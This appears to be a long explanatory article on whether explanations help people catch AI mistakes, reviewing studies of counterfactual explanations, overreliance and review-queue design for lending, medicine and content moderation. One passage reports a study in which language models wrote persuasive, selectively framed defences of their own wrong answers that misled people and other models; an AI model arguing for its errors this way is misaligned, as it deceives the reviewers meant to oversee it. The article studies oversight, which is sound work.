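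Everyone used two versions of the system. One showed a chart of the three measurements that mattered most to the AI's answer, comparing the patient's stroke-affected side with the other side. The other showed the same chart plus written counterfactual explanations generated by DiCE. In one example, the AI would have changed its answer from "full range of motion" to "limited" if the patient's shoulder and elbow had moved less. The experiment therefore tests what counterfactual explanations add to a feature attribution chart.

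Lee and Chew expected counterfactual explanations to make people think harder. A list of important measurements mostly gives people reasons to agree with the AI, while a counterfactual explanation makes them consider what would have led to a different answer.

The AI normally did well on these videos, but the researchers chose eight cases for each version so that it was wrong on five. "Wrong" means its assessment differed from that of one expert therapist who had assessed the videos earlier. Therapists often disagree about such movements, so some of the AI's mistakes may have been matters of opinion.

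Lee and Chew measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of a class that somebody finds) with precision. For a therapist looking for patients with limited movement, precision is the share of the patients she labels "limited" who really are. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose she labels ten patients "limited", eight of them correctly, and misses another eight who should have had that label. Her precision is 80% and her recall is 50%, so her F1 score is 62 out of 100. This is slightly below the plain average of 65 because F1 gives more weight to the lower of precision and recall. A fall of 18 F1 points does not mean 18 more mistakes in every 100 cases.

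The table shows how far people's scores fell, compared with their own first assessments, after they saw a wrong answer from the AI.

| Participants | Chart only | Chart and counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | −8.6 | −2.8 |
| Laypeople | −18.0 | −14.0 |

Counterfactual explanations reduced the damage, but both groups would still have done better on these cases if they had never seen the AI's answer. Laypeople lost more than therapists with either version, presumably because they had less reason to trust their own judgement.

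### What the 21% counts

According to the paper's abstract, counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance on wrong answers by 21%. That figure is a net gain of 29 correct decisions out of 136 across all cases, including those where the AI was right. Lee and Chew also report the counts behind it, and the percentages below are those counts divided by the number of decisions of each kind.

| Participants | Extra wrong answers rejected | Extra right answers rejected | Net gain in correct decisions |
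|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) | 5 of 56 |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 24 of 80 |
| Everyone | 39 of 85 (46%) | 10 of 51 (20%) | 29 of 136 |

The drop in accepted mistakes is much larger than a reader of the abstract would expect, but the therapists became more willing to reject the AI whether it was right or wrong. They still did better overall because the AI was wrong on most of the cases. In the queue of 100 borderline applications described earlier, the system is wrong on 45. At the same rates, reviewers like these therapists would correct about 14 more mistakes and introduce about 16 new ones, while reviewers like the laypeople would correct about 25 more and introduce 7.

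Those rates are probably too high, because the counts are hard to reconcile with the F1 scores. When the AI was wrong, laypeople were right 56 percentage points more often with counterfactual explanations than with the chart alone. Yet the change in F1 score from people's first assessment to their final one differed by only 4 points between the two versions. Most likely, people were already doing much better from the video alone in the cases with counterfactual explanations, perhaps because those cases were easier. If so, the explanations caused only a small part of the 21%.

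The two measures also differ on who benefited more. Laypeople did by the counts, but therapists did by the F1 scores, where their loss shrank by 5.8 points, compared with 4.0 for laypeople. The experiment had 17 participants, too few to settle this. Its results are a reason to run a larger study, and so is Cau and Spano's similar but weak result on wrong predictions about loans.

### Less trust and more work

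Participants rated their trust in the system at about 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with counterfactual explanations. Lee and Chew consider the lower figure better calibrated because the AI was right on only 37.5% of the cases. But a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, and participants may have given lower ratings only because they disliked the added text. If they would also rate the AI 45 in normal use, when it is right far more often, their trust would be much too low.

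People also found the version with counterfactual explanations less useful, more frustrating and harder work. They took 75 seconds per case with it, compared with 57 with the other version. They said they would be less willing to use it, although they were evenly split when asked directly which version they preferred. One therapist found the chart "faster to read", while another thought the counterfactual explanations gave a useful second view.

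After wrong answers from the AI, participants also agreed with each other more if they had seen only the chart, and less if they had also seen counterfactual explanations. Two therapists assessing the same patient may agree because both saw the same wrong answer, which could mislead a hospital that treats agreement as a sign that the assessment is right. A lender with two reviewers per file should therefore get at least one reviewer's opinion before that reviewer sees the system's answer.

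### How an explanation can expose or hide a mistake

Lee and Chew's participants could partly check the explanations against the video. Suppose the AI reports a full range of motion, and the explanation is that it would have reported a limited one if the elbow had bent less. A therapist who sees in the video that the elbow barely bends can conclude that the camera misjudged the joint's position and that the AI's answer depends on this false measurement. But the explanations gave targets such as 0.65 for the shoulder and 0.19 for the elbow, and few people could compare such numbers with a video. A description such as "if the elbow had bent half as far" would have been easier to check.

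A reviewer can also spot a mistake when the named fact is correct but should not affect the answer, as with the boat owner's empty December. But a suspicious fact does not always mean a wrong answer. De-Arteaga, Schoeffer and Kühl studied an AI that read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw which words the AI had relied on. The McCombs School of Business reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule it when those words were about gender, such as "he" or "she", than when they were about the job, such as "research". ScienceBlog adds that rejections based on gender words were no more accurate than the others, and that neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than no explanation. An employer may still have to discard an answer reached for a bad reason on legal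 grounds, but doing so will not necessarily make its decisions more accurate.

An explanation can lead a reviewer to miss a mistake by drawing attention to the wrong part of the file. Suppose the system approves a loan for a taxi driver, and the reviewer reads that it would have refused him if he had missed a payment. The card company confirms that he has never missed one, so the reviewer approves the loan. But somebody entered the driver's takings as his income without subtracting fuel and car rental, so the file overstates his income by £10,000. The explanation was valid and the reviewer checked it properly, but the mistake was in another entry. A complete list of the changes that would reverse the decision would have included his income if the error was large enough to affect the outcome.

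A successful check can also make a reviewer too confident. With the clerk's earlier figures (an 8% chance of a false entry, a score of 0.46 and a corrected score of 0.58), the chance that the refusal is right before the phone call is

0.92 × 0.54 + 0.08 × 0.42 = 0.53.

If the card company confirms the missed payment, that chance rises only to 0.54. The reviewer has verified only one entry, and the case is almost as doubtful as before, though he may feel that he has verified the refusal.

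### Tests with doctors

Researchers can test whether explanations expose mistakes by planting mistakes and counting how many people notice them, but they rarely do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

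In one of the two studies that found harm, by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time, although the researchers had included cases that the AI misclassified. In the other, Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed help with diagnosing breast cancer, including confidence scores and maps of the tumour's position. The more detail the clinicians saw beyond the AI's answer, the less accurate they were.

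Ud Din and colleagues left the largest experiment they describe out of their main count because people had designed its explanations by hand. In it, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Some saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most, and some also saw numbers describing what the AI had found. Neither display reduced the radiologists' overreliance on the AI's wrong suggestions.

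Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eyes and found that they did not spend more time looking at explanations when the AI's advice was dangerous. They probably would have if they had used the explanations to detect bad advice, so this is evidence that the explanations failed to alert them. It does not show that the explanations drew their eyes away from the mistake. To test that, researchers would need to plant a mistake in one place and use an explanation that points to another. None of these experiments with planted mistakes or eye tracking tested ordinary counterfactual explanations, so it is still unknown how often such explanations hide a mistake.

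An explanation can also seem to help when nearly all the benefit comes from the AI's answer. Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They answered alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a saliency map, a kind of heatmap.

| What the neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| AI's prediction added | 87.7% |
| Saliency map added | 88.5% |

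The prediction raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and the map raised it by another 0.8, which was not statistically significant. If every neurosurgeon graded every scan, 0.8 points is about seven of 875 decisions. Of the decisions that people changed because of the map, 31% changed for the worse. A study that compared only accuracy before the prediction with accuracy after the map would have attributed the full six-point gain to the map.

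### Altered X-rays

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations, in which they include counterfactual ones, are more promising than heatmaps. The strongest study they cite for this is *GANterfactual*, by Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022). The experiment was careful, but it did not test whether people catch an AI's mistakes, and almost none of its participants had a medical background.

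Mertes and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, where it appears as cloudy areas in the lungs. The network was right 91.7% of the time. They then trained a generator, a program that makes images, to turn an X-ray that the network classifies as healthy into one that it classifies as diseased, or the reverse, while changing as little else as possible. A standard generator trained only on healthy and diseased X-rays reversed the network's classification in 38% of cases. When the researchers also penalised the generator for every altered image that failed to reverse the classification, the share rose to 95%. An altered image can therefore match what the generator learned about healthy X-rays and still not be a valid counterfactual explanation, because the network still classifies it as diseased.

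The 118 participants, of whom only eight reported experience in healthcare, each saw 12 X-rays, six of which the AI had misclassified. One group could move a slider that gradually turned each X-ray into its altered version. The other two groups had a slider that added highlighting from an attribution method, either LIME or LRP. Participants first gave their own diagnosis, then predicted the AI's.

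The group shown altered X-rays predicted the AI's answers much better than the other two groups, by about 1.5 standard deviations. They were also better at describing what the AI based its answers on. People who saw highlighting often thought the answers depended on the abdomen or the spine, when they actually depended on the cloudiness of the lungs.

Part of the advantage in predicting probably came from a clue in the altered images that the highlighting lacked. An altered X-ray always belongs to the opposite class, so if the lungs become cloudier as the slider moves, the AI must have classified the original as healthy. This clue would not help reviewers, because they already see the AI's answer. The better understanding of what the AI looks for could help them, but the study did not measure whether participants used it to recognise wrong answers.

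The review also overstates the result on trust. It reports that counterfactual explanations beat both highlighting methods on every measure, but in the original paper, trust was significantly higher than with LRP and not significantly higher than with LIME. Participants who saw LIME's highlighting trusted the AI about as much as those who saw altered X-rays, although they understood it much less well. More trust was hardly an advantage here, since the AI was wrong on half of the X-rays.

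Mertes and colleagues warn that their images may suit laypeople better than doctors. The generator is designed to produce images that the network classifies with certainty, so it exaggerates the change. This helps beginners see what matters, but an experienced radiologist might find it overdone. The researchers suggest aiming for a probability just past the threshold, such as 0.51, but had not tested this thoroughly. For a borderline X-ray, a smaller change would also show more accurately how close the decision was.

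### When the explanation argues for the wrong answer

A language model that has made a mistake can write a persuasive defence of it. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers asked language models to explain wrong answers, and the explanations made those answers look right to people and to other language models. The models often reframed the question or mentioned only the details that favoured the answer. The size of the effect on people is uncertain because the human raters hardly agreed with each other.

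A counterfactual explanation gives the model less room to make a poor decision sound reasonable, provided that the lender tests whether the named change would reverse the decision. The model can choose which fact to name, but describing a change well doesn't make it reverse the decision. By contrast, a paragraph about prudent lending would fit almost any refusal.

A fluent explanation may not improve on a bare recommendation, even when nobody has planted a mistake. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation. According to an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), the AI was GPT-4, and the screeners were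 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community.

The written explanations did not improve decisions compared with recommendations alone, and there were signs that they led people to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. For a lender, the nearest equivalent to such an idea is the boat owner's application. A language model could easily write a sensible paragraph about the risks of irregular income, and a reviewer convinced by it might never ask when the fishing season starts.

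## How should a review queue choose and present its checks?

The simplest way to choose which cases to send reviewers for a fact check is by the model's score. This can save a lot of work, but it misses some of the cases where a check would help most.

### Choosing cases by score

Google employs human raters to decide whether reported comments break its rules on hate speech, harassment and other harmful content. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a language model, Google's PaLM 2, can dismiss the clearly harmless comments first. The researchers ask the model whether a comment breaks a rule and use the probability of the answer "yes" as the comment's score. Comments that score below a low cut-off leave the queue, and raters decide the rest.

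In a 30-day pilot, the model scored 2,700 reported items, but raters still made every decision. By comparing the model's scores with the raters' decisions, Thomas and colleagues estimate that the model could have dismissed 41.5% of the queue while passing on 95.1% of the harmful items.

About 90% of the reports in this queue are unfounded. Out of 1,000 reports, the model would dismiss 415, including about five harmful ones. Raters would receive the other 585, about 95 of them harmful. That would raise the share of harmful items in their queue from 10% to 16%.

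Many of those 585 would not be borderline, because a single low cut-off also sends raters the obviously harmful comments. A second, high cut-off could remove these automatically, but it is harder to set. In simulated queues, when Thomas and colleagues allowed 5% of automatic removals to be mistakes, the model could remove 49% of harassing comments and nearly all election misinformation. When they allowed only 1%, no cut-off worked for harassment or hate speech.

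Sending doubtful cases to people helps only if they judge those cases better than the model does. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, they did not. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people did better on a fact-checking task. A model that could search the web judged whether 1,918 sentences by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Using people's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

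Unlike participants in the income experiments, these people could look facts up online, which probably explains much of their advantage. But their 71.3% comes from majority votes of about five or six people per sentence. Voting raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% across all the sentences, so a lender with one reviewer per file should expect a smaller gain. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences.

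### Mistakes that a score does not reveal

A queue of low-confidence cases leaves out the system's confident mistakes. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) found many mistakes by automatic filters in five years of records from 24 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where volunteer moderators work alongside bots. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that one moderator approved a comment or post and another removed it, with bots counted as moderators.

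In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot removed a joke in which a user called himself a "europoor", because the word was on a list of racist terms. Another, enforcing a ban on transgender topics, searched for "tren" and removed a comment containing "entrenched".

A keyword filter has no confidence score, so nobody could find these comments by looking for low scores. A moderator shown the reversing change, that the bot would have kept the comment without the letters "tren", could immediately see that the removal was an accident. Platforms could show moderators the word that triggered each automatic removal and ask them to check a random sample of removals, regardless of how certain the system was.

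A lender's model can confidently approve an applicant whose file overstates his income. The value of checking a file depends on the score the model would give after any errors were corrected, so the lender should also check cases outside the borderline band where a single, plausible error would reverse the decision.

Another way to find cases is to look for disagreement between the model and a person. In Thomas and colleagues' retrospective test on 80,000 decisions, the model disagreed with the raters 7.4% of the time. The researchers examined 400 of these disagreements themselves. Depending on the policy, they sided with the rater in 43% to 52% of cases and with the model in 34% to 49%. In the remaining 5% to 16%, they lacked the context to decide. These last cases are good candidates for a check because someone might find the missing context. But the researchers were not trained policy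 experts, so their verdicts are uncertain too.

### When moderators disagree with each other

Only 8% of the Reddit disputes, or roughly one in every hundred cases overall, began and ended with an action by a person. Alipour and colleagues also state that 54% of disputes involved only people, which is impossible if bots acted first in more than 87% of them. The 54% may instead be the share of actions taken by people in disputes.

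Language models do badly on disputes between people. Alipour and colleagues gave six models a community's rules and a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. They measured performance by F1 score, averaged over approvals and removals. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without a dispute, 0.59 on cases where a person had corrected a bot, and about 0.51 on disputes between people, which is close to what guessing would achieve.

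One reason may be that the models did not see the rest of the conversation. Another is that the researchers counted the last action as correct. If two moderators disagree about what a rule means, the "correct" answer is the opinion of whoever acted last, and no model could reliably predict that from the comment.

Checking a fact cannot settle a disagreement about what a rule means. The study does not show how many disputes are about meaning, but some commonly disputed categories do depend on facts. For example, moderators often disagree about "brigading", in which a group of users from one community floods another. A moderator could check the users' recent activity to see where they came from. Trolling is harder to check because it depends on the user's intent, and moderators may also disagree about how much provocation their rules allow.

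Alipour and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones. They found that moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served 51 days longer on average, and they interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. The evidence for that is weak, since senior moderators may just have more authority to overrule others, and the communities studied were mostly political ones that had chosen to publish their records. Still, a senior moderator can decide what a rule should mean.

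### Testing an explanation before a reviewer sees it

A reviewer can waste time checking a fact that the system's decision does not depend on. The anti-money-laundering system by Torres and colleagues includes tests for this. A proposed change must reverse the result of the separate rules or scoring model, be plausible, and stay within a limit on how much it alters. The limit keeps changes small, but not necessarily minimal. The language model then runs again on the altered alert, and the system checks that the language model's new reasons fit the new facts.

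A second test removes a document that the language model called important and runs the model again. If the model relied on that document, it should stop citing it and adjust its reasons or recommendation. The table compares the full system with the language model alone and with a version that adds retrieved evidence, such as bank policies and customer records, but does not test any changes.

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | Full system |
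|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts with a valid reversing change | 28% | 41% | 58% |
| Model responds properly when evidence disappears | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that it escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

The second row is the most encouraging for reviewers, although the full system still failed this test about a quarter of the time. The first row is harder to interpret because even a perfect system would not reach 100%. Some alerts have so much evidence against the customer that no small change should lead to a dismissal.

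Torres and colleagues also define a stability test, which measures how often the recommendation stays the same after irrelevant edits, such as reordering equivalent transactions. They report no result for it, although borderline recommendations are the most likely to change after such edits.

No investigators took part in the evaluation, so the results do not show that people made better decisions.

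### One change, several or a range

Torres and colleagues suggest limiting the system to one or two tested changes per alert, mainly to save computing time. Reviewers may also prefer fewer, since participants in Cau and Spano's loan experiment struggled with three altered applications, each with eleven entries. But neither study compared one change with several, so the best number is unknown. A sensible compromise is to show the most valuable check first and keep the complete list one click away.

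For a number such as income, a reviewer could see one value or a range. Röber and colleagues compared the two in an experiment where 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, and another saw feature attributions. A third saw one altered house that the AI would have valued at €50,000 less, and a fourth saw a range of values for each feature that would have had the same effect.

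In the first 20 cases, participants saw the AI's estimate before giving their own. Only the group with ranges came significantly closer to the true prices than the group without explanations. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, despite the claim in the abstract that ranges are clearly superior. On the researchers' standardised scale, ranges reduced errors by 0.16, slightly more than the 0.12 for single values (p = 0.079). When participants later predicted the AI's estimates, no group did significantly better than another.

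In the last part, participants chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often when they could see all ten facts about the house, but the groups behaved alike when the researchers hid three of them. Participants generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI was often sensible, but doing so would help much less near a decision threshold.

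The experiment didn't involve reversing a decision or verifying anything, so it only weakly supports using ranges in a review queue. The better reason to use them is that a reviewer who finds that the clerk earns £36,000 can see at once that this falls within "£34,000 or more".

### Showing where to look without giving the answer

In a separate pilot at Google, Thomas and colleagues highlighted the words behind the language model's verdict. Raters who had volunteered used the highlights for two weeks, and the researchers compared their decisions with those from the previous two weeks. The raters' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in the time they took.

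These gains are large, but no group worked without highlighting in the same two weeks, so practice, an easier set of comments or the volunteers' enthusiasm could explain part of the improvement. The highlighted words also don't count as reversing changes, because nobody tested whether the verdict would have been different without them.

Highlighting can lead people to agree with the model, because a rater who sees a marked insult can guess the model's verdict. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on the model when they saw its answer, reasoning and confidence, and did better when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found. With this more limited help on the 280 doubtful sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that people were right on about 85% of those sentences.

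As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and displays that suggested an answer made them less accurate. An organisation should therefore test its display again after reviewers have used it for some time.

The queue could show the clerk's reviewer the question "Did the applicant miss the payment due in March?" along with the card company's phone number, which would be equivalent to showing only the evidence. The reviewer would make the same check as if told that the system would have approved the loan without the missed payment, but the question wouldn't reveal that the system refused the loan. None of these experiments tested such questions, so this is only a reasonable extension of what Jain and colleagues found.

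Asking reviewers to check the record also keeps them from mistaking a counterfactual for a reason to change their decision. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes how judges reacted to counterfactual explanations from a tool that recommends conditions for releasing defendants before trial. One explanation mentioned a pending charge that the defendant did not have. One judge first said that such a charge could change the decision, then objected that nothing had changed. Another realised that the defendant was still the same person and kept the original decision. The judges were right not to change their decisions because of an imaginary charge. If they had instead been asked whether the court record showed a pending charge, they would have had something to check.

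### Before or after the reviewer's own decision

Reviewers can give their own decision before they see the system's answer, but the answer can still influence their final decision. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own assessment, then saw an AI's, and on average moved about halfway towards it. For example, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw 40% would settle on about 30%. The experts moved further under time pressure, which is common in a review queue.

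A short delay may help people who trust the system too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users whose trust was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation before they could decide. Their decisions became more accurate, and they followed the AI more appropriately. A message that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, had no such benefit.

The evidence favours asking reviewers to do the check and record a decision before they see the system's answer. If seeing the answer then leads them to change right decisions to wrong ones as often as it leads them to correct wrong ones, the organisation can stop showing it.

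### Contrasting two answers

An explanation can also compare the AI's answer with the answer a person would probably give. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for imaginary characters. The researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on ordinary people's. If the AI recommended running and most people would choose pilates, the explanation might be that running is better for losing weight because it is a cardio exercise.

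This differs from a counterfactual explanation, which would name a change to the character that makes pilates the better choice. When there are only two possible answers, such as approving or refusing a loan, the distinction largely disappears.

Participants completed five cases alone, then fourteen with the AI's help, then another five alone. The AI was right in 71% of the cases where it helped. The table shows participants' accuracy in those cases, how often they accepted the AI's wrong answers, and their accuracy in the last five cases, adjusted for their performance in the first five.

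| Explanation | Accuracy with help | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the likely human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, shown afterwards | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People learned significantly more when the explanation contrasted the AI's choice with a likely human choice than when it only gave reasons for the AI's choice. But their decisions with the AI's help were no more accurate, and they accepted just as many of its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the explanation compared its choice with an even worse exercise, which made the mistake look good.

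In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, asking people to choose first made no significant difference to learning, accuracy or overreliance, but it made them feel less competent and less free to choose. Earlier experiments found that deciding first reduces overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this benefit disappeared because the explanation was a direct argument against the person's choice. A reviewer who has just made a decision may therefore do better with a neutral fact to check than with an argument for the system's answer.

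Buçinca and colleagues recommend these contrasts when the AI is confident, which excludes a queue of borderline cases. A lender could instead use them to train new reviewers on old cases with known outcomes. But the researchers tested learning immediately after the practice, so the improvement may not last.

### A reported comment, from score to check

Thomas and colleagues mention a comment that contained little more than "nice" and the number 88. Neo-Nazis use 88 as a code for "Heil Hitler", and the language model flagged the comment although the human rater had not. Suppose somebody reports a similar comment on a golf forum, where the rules ban Nazi codes. The forum could handle it as follows, with invented figures:

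1. The language model reads the comment ten times in separate conversations and votes to remove it six times. The case is borderline, so it goes to a moderator.
2. The forum asks the model what would have changed its answer and tests the proposals in new runs. With 87 in place of 88, the model keeps the comment in all ten.
3. The forum also makes an irrelevant edit, adding a full stop. The model still votes to remove the comment six times out of ten, so the result for 87 is unlikely to be random variation.
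4. The moderator sees the comment and a question, "What does 88 refer to here?", with a link to the conversation. The screen does not show the model's answer.
5. The moderator opens the link. The comment is a reply to a golfer who has just posted a score of 88, so the moderator keeps it.

If the comment had instead been a reply to a photograph of a swastika, the same check would have led the moderator to remove it. The check takes a few seconds, so it is worth doing even if most such comments turn out to be harmless.

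After the moderator has recorded a decision, the forum can run the model again with the golfer's post included. If the model still recommends removing the comment, it is probably not using the context, and the forum should expect the same mistake with other golf scores of 88.

### When the doubt is about the rule

Suppose the reported comment is instead "This user signs every post with 88. Please ban him." The model again outputs "remove" six times out of ten, and replacing 88 with 87 again reverses the answer. The moderator opens the conversation and confirms that the other user does sign his posts this way. Everybody now agrees on the facts, but the full rule is "No Nazi codes", and two moderators disagree about whether it covers someone who repeats a code to report it.

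The reversing change is the same as in the golfer's case, so it does not show which kind of doubt the moderator faces. The forum can find out by recording the answer to the factual question separately from the decision. If two moderators independently give the same answer but make opposite decisions, they probably disagree about the rule.

The question should then become "Does the ban on Nazi codes apply to people who quote them in a complaint?" It should go to whoever is responsible for the rules. A vote among several moderators would settle this comment, but another group might vote differently next week. A written answer also settles later cases, and the forum can add it to the model's instructions.

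The forum can group waiting comments whose decisions would be reversed by the same change, since some will raise the same question. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) found that people learned more about how a system works when one shared change explained many of its decisions. A moderator who sees twenty comments whose decisions all depend on 88 would quickly notice that the model reacts to the number itself. The moderator still needs to check each conversation separately, because some may be about golf.
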